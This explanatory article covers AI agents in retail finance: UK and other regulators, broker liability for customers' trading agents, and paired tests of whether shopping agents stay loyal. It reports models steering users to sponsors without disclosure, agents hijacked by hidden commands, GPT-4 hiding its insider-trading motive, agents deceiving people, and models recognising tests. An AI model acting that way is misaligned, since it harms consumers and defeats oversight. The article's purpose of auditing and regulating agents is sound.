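On 6 July 2026, the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. Mills expects consumers to let AI start transactions and carry out decisions within agreed limits, but he doubts that full autonomy would fit the current rules or be acceptable to the British public. He also argues that as people delegate more, the main risk shifts from harm within one firm to harm across the whole system, and he wants the FCA to have AI tools that can detect system-wide harm.

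According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA will review its perimeter, the boundary between firms that need its authorisation and firms that don't, within three to six months of the report, which means by early January 2027. The result could matter more to Dana's case than anything the SEC has said, because it could determine whether an AI company needs a licence when its agent manages a British customer's money. The law firm also expects examples of good and poor practice later in 2026.

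The Consumer Duty and the rules that make named senior managers accountable will stay as they are. UKTN's *Landmark review of AI in finance presents warning of risk* (2026) reported that the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, said relying on them had been critical to keeping pace with AI. Because the Consumer Duty applies even when a broker makes no recommendation, a British broker would find it harder than an American one to defend an agent connection with no limit on concentration.

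Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission plans principles-based guidance that would keep people accountable for an agent's work throughout (Srinivasan, 2026, *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption*). The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for financial institutions in November 2025, and these cover agents. ESMA's rule on suppliers' algorithms doesn't settle who answers for a connected agent, because the agent's user is a private customer, not an investment firm.

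### Should the broker answer for an agent it didn't choose?

Brokers have a reasonable case for refusing to cover losses caused by a customer's AI agent. Dana picked the agent, gave it instructions and decided how much money to risk. If she had bought the same shares on a tip from a newsletter or a friend, nobody would expect her broker to pay. A broker also can't inspect an outside company's model, which may change without notice.

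If brokers had to answer for every connected agent, they would probably allow only a few, and might favour their own. Customers might then go back to what Robinhood calls "workarounds or unofficial APIs", such as giving an agent their password, with no separate account to limit the damage it could do.

Refunds could also encourage gambling. Suppose a customer's agent makes bets that are equally likely to gain or lose $1,000, and the customer recovers half the losses by blaming the agent. The customer then makes $250 a bet on average at the broker's expense.

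The first argument for holding brokers responsible is that they chose to build the connection. In its launch announcement, Robinhood suggests strategies for agents, including buying shares that have fallen sharply and selling them when they recover. Payment for order flow also gives brokers a reason to want agents to trade often, especially in options. Unlike a newsletter, the broker's connection turns an agent's mistake into a trade within seconds.

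Robinhood's terms also make the customer responsible for monitoring agents' strategies, which Robinhood warns "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Elsewhere in the same announcement, Robinhood says its support team can review exactly what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did. Robinhood says it doesn't monitor agents, but it can apparently examine their conduct after a complaint, so the lack of monitoring is at least as much a choice as a technical limit.

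The arguments against holding brokers responsible are strongest for the quality of the agent's decisions. Robinhood can't practically check whether every outside agent is good at choosing shares, and Dana shouldn't expect it to. The arguments are much weaker for the account itself, because the broker alone controls which orders go through. A sensible division would make the broker responsible for the connection and the limits it offers, the agent's provider for following the customer's instructions, and the customer for the goal and the settings. US law doesn't clearly divide responsibility this way, but if it did, Dana's $1,600 claim would be against the provider, unless the broker had promised to enforce her 10% limit.

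### Which trading controls carry over

#### Limits on orders

A broker can enforce a limit without understanding the agent. Dana's 10% rule was only a sentence in her instructions, and the agent missed it. If she could enter the rule in her broker's app as a hard block, the broker would reject any order that would take her holding in one company above $500.

The limit has to apply to the total holding, or the agent could buy the same $4,500 of shares in nine orders of $500.

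Limits on single accounts also can't detect many agents making the same trade. If 20,000 customers' agents each put $500 into one small company after reading the same false story, they would spend $10 million. If $5 million of the company's shares normally change hands in a day, the price would jump and then probably fall back, and many of the customers would lose money. Only the broker can see this building up across its accounts, so the broker needs a limit or an alert for each company's shares as well as for each customer.

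#### Approvals

Citigroup's trader clicked through 711 warnings, and a customer who has to approve 15 trades a day will probably learn to do the same. It would work better to ask only about trades that are unusual for the account, such as a first purchase in a company or anything above a set amount.

The broker should write the approval message from its own data, because an agent that has misread a news story will describe the trade wrongly too. A message such as "This puts 90% of the account in one company; your limit is 10%" would have given Dana a fair chance to stop the purchase.

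The broker must also control the approval step. Robinhood's help page says that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has asked it not to seek approval. If that choice exists only as an instruction to the agent, a faulty agent could skip the approval, which it couldn't do if the choice were a setting at the broker.

Approvals also shift blame, because once Dana has tapped "yes", the broker and the provider can both say the decision was hers. That is fair if the message showed her the problem, but not if it showed only a company's name and a price.

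#### Logs

Whether Dana has a claim depends on records that several companies hold. For her trade, the log might look like this:

| Time | Event | Who has the record |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Dana tells the agent to keep at most 10% in one company | Agent provider |
| Thursday, 9:40:05 | Agent opens a news story from two years earlier | Agent provider |
| 9:40:09 | Model proposes buying $4,500 of shares | Agent provider, perhaps the developer |
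| 9:40:10 | Order arrives and passes the broker's checks | Broker |
| 9:40:11 | Order fills | Broker |

With only the last two rows, nobody could tell whether the agent made a mistake or Dana gave it a rash instruction. FINRA suggests that brokers keep the prompts and outputs of their own AI tools and record which version of a model they used and when. A broker could require the same records for any outside agent it connects. US brokers must keep order records for years, but an AI company that isn't registered with the SEC has no such obligation under securities law and could delete the conversation before Dana complains.

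#### A stop function outside the supplier's hands

An agent's provider shouldn't be the only party able to stop it. The provider may not notice a fault, or the fault may be in its own systems. Robinhood lets the customer disconnect an agent, which solves part of the problem. But in its announcement, Robinhood doesn't promise that disconnecting also cancels orders already waiting in the market, which a kill switch must do under RTS 6.

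Customers can't watch their agents while they sleep. Suppose Dana's agent gets stuck overnight and repeatedly buys and sells the same cryptocurrency with all of her $5,000, and each round costs her 0.1% of what remains. After 200 rounds she has lost about $907. If the broker's system had stopped the agent after 20 rounds, she would have lost about $99. A broker that earns something on every trade has little financial reason to build such a stop, so it is a good candidate for a requirement.

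The broker also needs to be able to stop a single agent or model across all its accounts. If a faulty update reaches 30,000 customers at once, waiting for each of them to notice would take far too long. The broker can act quickly only if every order has a label identifying the agent and model version behind it. Without these labels, the broker would have to disconnect every agent, including those closing losing positions at their customers' request.

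## Testing whether an AI agent is loyal to the consumer

An agent can stay within every spending limit and still buy whatever pays its deployer most. It is disloyal if its choices shift towards options that earn the deployer more and serve the customer worse. Disloyalty in this sense is a measurable pattern and does not require intent from the software.

Customers are unlikely to see the pattern themselves. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) found no requirement or standard method for disclosing the conflicts of interest of an agent's developer or deployer. A registered adviser would still have its ordinary duties. Their main example is Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which recommends and buys products. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether advertising relationships affect its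 recommendations. This shows that Amazon has an incentive to steer customers, but not that it does so.

### Where the bias can come from

Heron, a hypothetical shopping agent, is choosing a washing machine for Dana. One manufacturer pays Heron's deployer a 10% commission, and the others pay nothing.

The deployer can most easily favour its partner through the operator's instructions, which it gives the model before the customer's request and which the customer normally doesn't see. One line asking the model to prioritise partners is enough. The deployer could also train the model with rewards based on revenue, which would leave no written instruction to find. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) warns that biased training data and goals based on engagement can also divert automated advice from the client's interest.

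The bias may also come from outside the model. If the deployer's search tool lists the partner's machine first, the model may pick it even if its instructions are fair. Other sellers can pay for a high position or a label, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies tool servers that deliver advertisements to agents. A seller can also manipulate the agent with fake awards or hidden commands, which harms the customer just as much even if the deployer earns nothing from it.

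Even the agent's questions can steer the result. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this with a simulated shopping assistant. If the partner's machine is the quietest, Heron can ask Dana whether she minds noise and never ask about running costs, which matter more to her. Dana answers truthfully, and the recommendation software, which has no information about any sponsor, follows her answer.

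### Assistants told to favour a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as travel assistants. The operator's instructions encouraged each model to favour certain airlines but didn't order it to. The model then chose between a sponsored flight and a comparable one at about half the price. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for every run, so a model's bias towards a particular airline couldn't explain the results. They ran each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer 100 times.

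Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor, so a reviewer who tests a model with only one kind of invented customer could badly misjudge it.

In another test, the customer asked to book a flight on a specific airline that wasn't a sponsor. Many models still brought up a sponsored flight, and when they did, they didn't disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best record on several other measures but left out the sponsorship in at least 95% of these cases. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so fact-checking the models' answers would not have caught the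 missing disclosures.

The most serious result concerned customers in financial trouble. Each model had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make short-term, high-cost loans, when this was necessary for the customer's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended them in at most 1% of runs, while every other model tested did so in more than 60%.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten downloadable models and two older OpenAI models. The rate of sponsored recommendations ranged from 17% to 81%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average rate fell from 47% to 1% for the ten downloadable models and from 53% to zero for the other two. This can help someone reading a chatbot's answer, but it won't help a customer who has delegated the whole purchase and never sees a table.

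Both studies measured what a model does when its deployer hints that it should favour a sponsor. They can't show how many deployers give such hints.

### What happens when people take the advice

An agent that only makes recommendations harms people only if they follow its recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep. They secretly picked a random fifth of the books to be "sponsored" and compared five ways of promoting them.

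| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

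The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was small enough to be due to chance, which further weakens the case for disclosure as a remedy. The five models in the experiment, including Claude Opus 4.5, didn't differ significantly in persuasiveness. So a model that often resists a hint to favour a sponsor may still comply with a direct order, at least when the product is as harmless as a book.

The 61.2% figure doesn't measure harm, however. The sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, and people who had been persuaded were about as likely as the rest to keep their book instead of taking a dollar.

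### Agents swayed by positions and labels

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as shopping agents that made the choice themselves. Each agent saw a mock shop with eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one. The researchers created 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, randomly changing positions, labels, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews.

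They then fitted a standard model of choice, which gives each product a score U:

chance of choosing a product = e^U ÷ (sum of e^U for all eight products)

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label from the shop added 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^1.06, or 2.89. This raises a 10% chance of purchase to 24.3%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same label raised a 10% chance to 42.6%. A "Sponsored" label lowered a 10% chance to between 7.9% and 8.9% for all three models.

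A shop that wants an agent to choose a product therefore gains little by labelling it as an advertisement, but a lot by endorsing it or moving it. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to select it. GPT-4.1 instead selected products in the first column much more often. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the effects persisted when they received a plain list instead of a web page.

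Sellers can exploit agents too. The researchers had a second AI rewrite one product's description without inventing features. This significantly raised the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the cases, once by 23.6 percentage points. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six leading models were highly susceptible to nudges in screen design, and that more reasoning changed which nudges worked but did not remove the problem.

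A newer test found similar weaknesses. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, November 2026) reported on 6,156 Christmas shopping runs with nine models. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought the obviously fake deal.

### Markets where agents buy from agents

Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which one set of agents shopped for customers and another set sold for businesses. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, used up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with invented restaurants in one version and contractors in the other. They scored each purchase as:

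customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $12 on average, it is worth $24 to the customer, so an agent that buys it for $10 gains the customer $14. But if the customer asked for outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, fit is 0 and the customer loses $10.

Some models came close to the best possible total gain for customers when a perfect search tool gave them the three best matches. With a more realistic search tool, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 when the number of results rose from three to 100.

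The agents also tended to take the first offer they received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases, and rarely chose the third. These agents had no sponsor and were trying to serve their customers, so this was a mistake, not disloyalty. But a deployer could profit from it by letting its partners answer first, without changing the agent's instructions.

Models varied widely in how well they resisted sellers' tricks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by fake awards, invented reviews and hidden commands, whereas hidden commands often redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest seller. The leading models also showed little preference for businesses listed first in the search results, unlike the agents in Allouah and colleagues' shop. Results from one marketplace may therefore be of little use in predicting how agents behave in another.

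### Why the agent's explanation isn't enough

An early demonstration suggests that asking an agent why it made a choice is not a reliable substitute for these experiments. In 2023 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 trade shares for an invented firm that was under pressure to improve its results. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger and often traded on it, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It then usually hid the real reason for the trade from its manager.

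GPT-4 is long out of date, and the closest evidence on newer models comes from other situations. In the payday loan test, some later models refused a harmful aim that others accepted. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite an August 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases, including attempts to deceive real people. These results don't show whether a 2026 model would trade on the tip, but they are reason enough to judge an agent by its purchases rather than its account of them. *FinSafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for financial uses of AI, has a category for insider trading.

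### A paired test of Heron

As with a robo-adviser, a reviewer can run a paired test on Heron in which only the commission changes.

The reviewer invents 1,560 customers with different budgets, homes and needs. Each customer has a choice of two washing machines. The partner's machine costs $412 and has a longer warranty, and the other costs $400. Some customers would value the longer warranty at more than $12 and others wouldn't, so a fair agent should pick the partner's machine about half the time. Neither machine carries a commission in the first set of runs, or arm, but the partner's carries a 10% commission in the second.

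Everything else has to stay the same, including the model version, the order of the products and the wording of the request. Every run starts in a new session so that nothing carries over from the last one. The reviewer also has to change the commission everywhere Heron's systems use it. If the search tool ranks products by commission and the reviewer edits only the model's instructions, the test will miss the bias.

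The first arm should have no sponsorship, rather than a low commission. When Wu and colleagues told models that the commission was 1%, 10% or 20%, the rate had no consistent effect, partly because many models already favoured the sponsor heavily. Comparing 1% with 20% could therefore miss bias that is present at both rates.

The reviewer must decide in advance what counts as choosing a product. For an agent that buys, the choice is the purchase. For one that only advises, *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) sensibly counts a recommendation even if the agent adds a generic disclaimer such as "do your own research".

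#### How many runs it takes

Chance alone will make the two arms differ a little. A reviewer normally accepts a 5% risk of seeing a bias that isn't there (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting one that is (80% power). These two choices give the figures 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two arms:

runs per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

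For a rise from 50% to 55%, this is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560.

| Rise in choices of the partner's machine | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 39,200 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% to 60% | 380 |
| 50% to 70% | 90 |

Wu and colleagues ran each combination 100 times, which is enough to detect the large effects they found. But a test with 100 runs per arm would detect a rise from 50% to 55% only about 11% of the time. The larger test is still cheap. It takes about 3,120 runs across both arms, which would cost $312 at an assumed 10 cents a run.

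The formula treats all the runs as independent, which is cautious here because each customer appears in both arms. If adding the commission moves 10% of customers to the partner's machine and 5% away from it, the net rise is still five points, but a test that compares each customer's two results needs only about 470 customers. Running 20 customers 78 times each and counting them as 1,560 independent cases would overstate the evidence, because the results would mostly reflect how Heron treats those 20 people.

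A reviewer who runs the test in 20 product categories at 5% significance should expect about one false alarm, so they should rerun the test in any category where the agent fails before accusing anyone.

#### Bias from training

The reviewer can test whether Heron learned in training to favor the partner's brand by swapping the two manufacturers' names while leaving the prices and features where they are. If Heron's choice follows the name, it has a brand preference. Changing the commission won't reveal this preference, because the preference affects both arms equally.

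That preference might be fair, because some brands are more reliable. To check whether the deployer introduced it, the reviewer can run the same test on the developer's original model, without the deployer's further training. A preference that appears only in the deployer's version needs an explanation.

### Estimating the harm

Suppose Heron picks the partner's machine in 780 of 1,560 runs without the commission and in 858 of 1,560 runs with it, a rise from 50% to 55%. If Heron makes a million such purchases a year, the commission changes about 50,000 of them.

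Those 50,000 customers each pay $12 more for a longer warranty. If they value it at $4 on average, each loses $8, and together they lose $400,000 a year. The deployer collects $41.20 on each of these sales, or about $2.1 million. The customers' loss averages 40 cents across all one million purchases.

The test has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 8.5 points, which puts the loss between $120,000 and $680,000. The $8 figure is also uncertain, and a reviewer could improve that estimate by asking real customers what they would pay for the warranty.

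The result applies only to close choices like this one. If the partner's machine cost $100 more, Heron might choose it less often but cost the customer more each time. The reviewer should test several price gaps and weight each result by how often that gap occurs in real purchases. If Heron only gives advice, the reviewer also has to multiply each result by the share of customers who follow the advice.

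### If the agent recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from a real purchase might behave well only in the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether 746 recorded conversations and coding sessions came from tests or real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means the model would rate a test as more test-like than a real session 89% of the time. The newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest.

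This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted or behave differently as a result. The evidence on those two questions is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

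A paired test doesn't remove this problem. If Heron acts loyally whenever a situation looks like a test, it will pick the partner's machine half the time in both arms and pass.

Records of real purchases are the best answer. The deployer should keep each request, the options Heron saw, the commission on each option and the final choice. A supervisor can then remove customers' names and replay the requests with and without the commission. Because these requests are real, they should look much less like a test. The supervisor can also check whether Heron's choices changed when a commission changed.

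Better still, the deployer could hide commissions from Heron's systems for a random half of live purchases. At a million purchases a year, it would collect the 3,120 cases it needs in just over a day.

### If the agent changes after the test

A test that an agent passes in March may be poor evidence of how it will behave in June. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference in Allouah and colleagues' shop switched from the bottom row to the top. A seller that had paid for a place on the bottom row would have immediately lost its advantage, and any earlier test of that placement would have been out of date.

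Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, compared with the roughly 71% they inferred from the original study. They think model updates are the simplest explanation for the difference. The comparison is approximate, though, because they calculated the 71% from a fitted equation instead of counting recommendations.

The deployer therefore needs to record the model version behind every purchase and the date of each change to the instructions, search tool and commissions. It also needs to keep access to the old version after an update, so that a reviewer can run both versions on the same cases. This test is small enough to repeat after every update.

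A supervisor testing a new product should also save every answer and read a sample. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, a second model that scored the answers reached its output limit before giving a verdict. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when they expected about 65%. They found the error only because they had published results to compare with, which a supervisor testing a new product won't have.

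### If the supervisor can't see the instructions

A supervisor without inside access can shop with Heron like any customer, but it can't set the commission to zero. It could compare Heron with an agent whose deployer has no deal with the manufacturer, although the two agents will differ in many other ways. It should at least test the app that customers use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbots' product recommendations, notes that the interface for software developers can give different answers from the consumer app.

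A proper test needs the deployer's cooperation. The supervisor should be able to read the operator's instructions and their past versions, the ranking rules, the table of commissions and the rules that determine which questions Heron asks. The supervisor also needs a test account in which it can change the commission.

Examiners can't assume an agent is loyal because the deployer's files tell it to act only in the customer's interest. They also have to run it. When Wu and colleagues gave models that instruction, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in some cases in over 90% of runs.

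Several companies may hold these records, as with the logs of Dana's share purchase. The developer knows how it trained the model, the deployer writes the instructions, and a retailer may control the search results. A supervisor with power over only one of them might be unable to find the source of a bias that the paired test revealed. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed a draft law, the AI AGENT Act, under which agent providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission and could not let their agents benefit the provider at the user's expense. To enforce that ban against Heron's deployer, the commission would need the table of commissions and the purchase logs, and might have to get the rankings from a retailer that isn't an agent provider.
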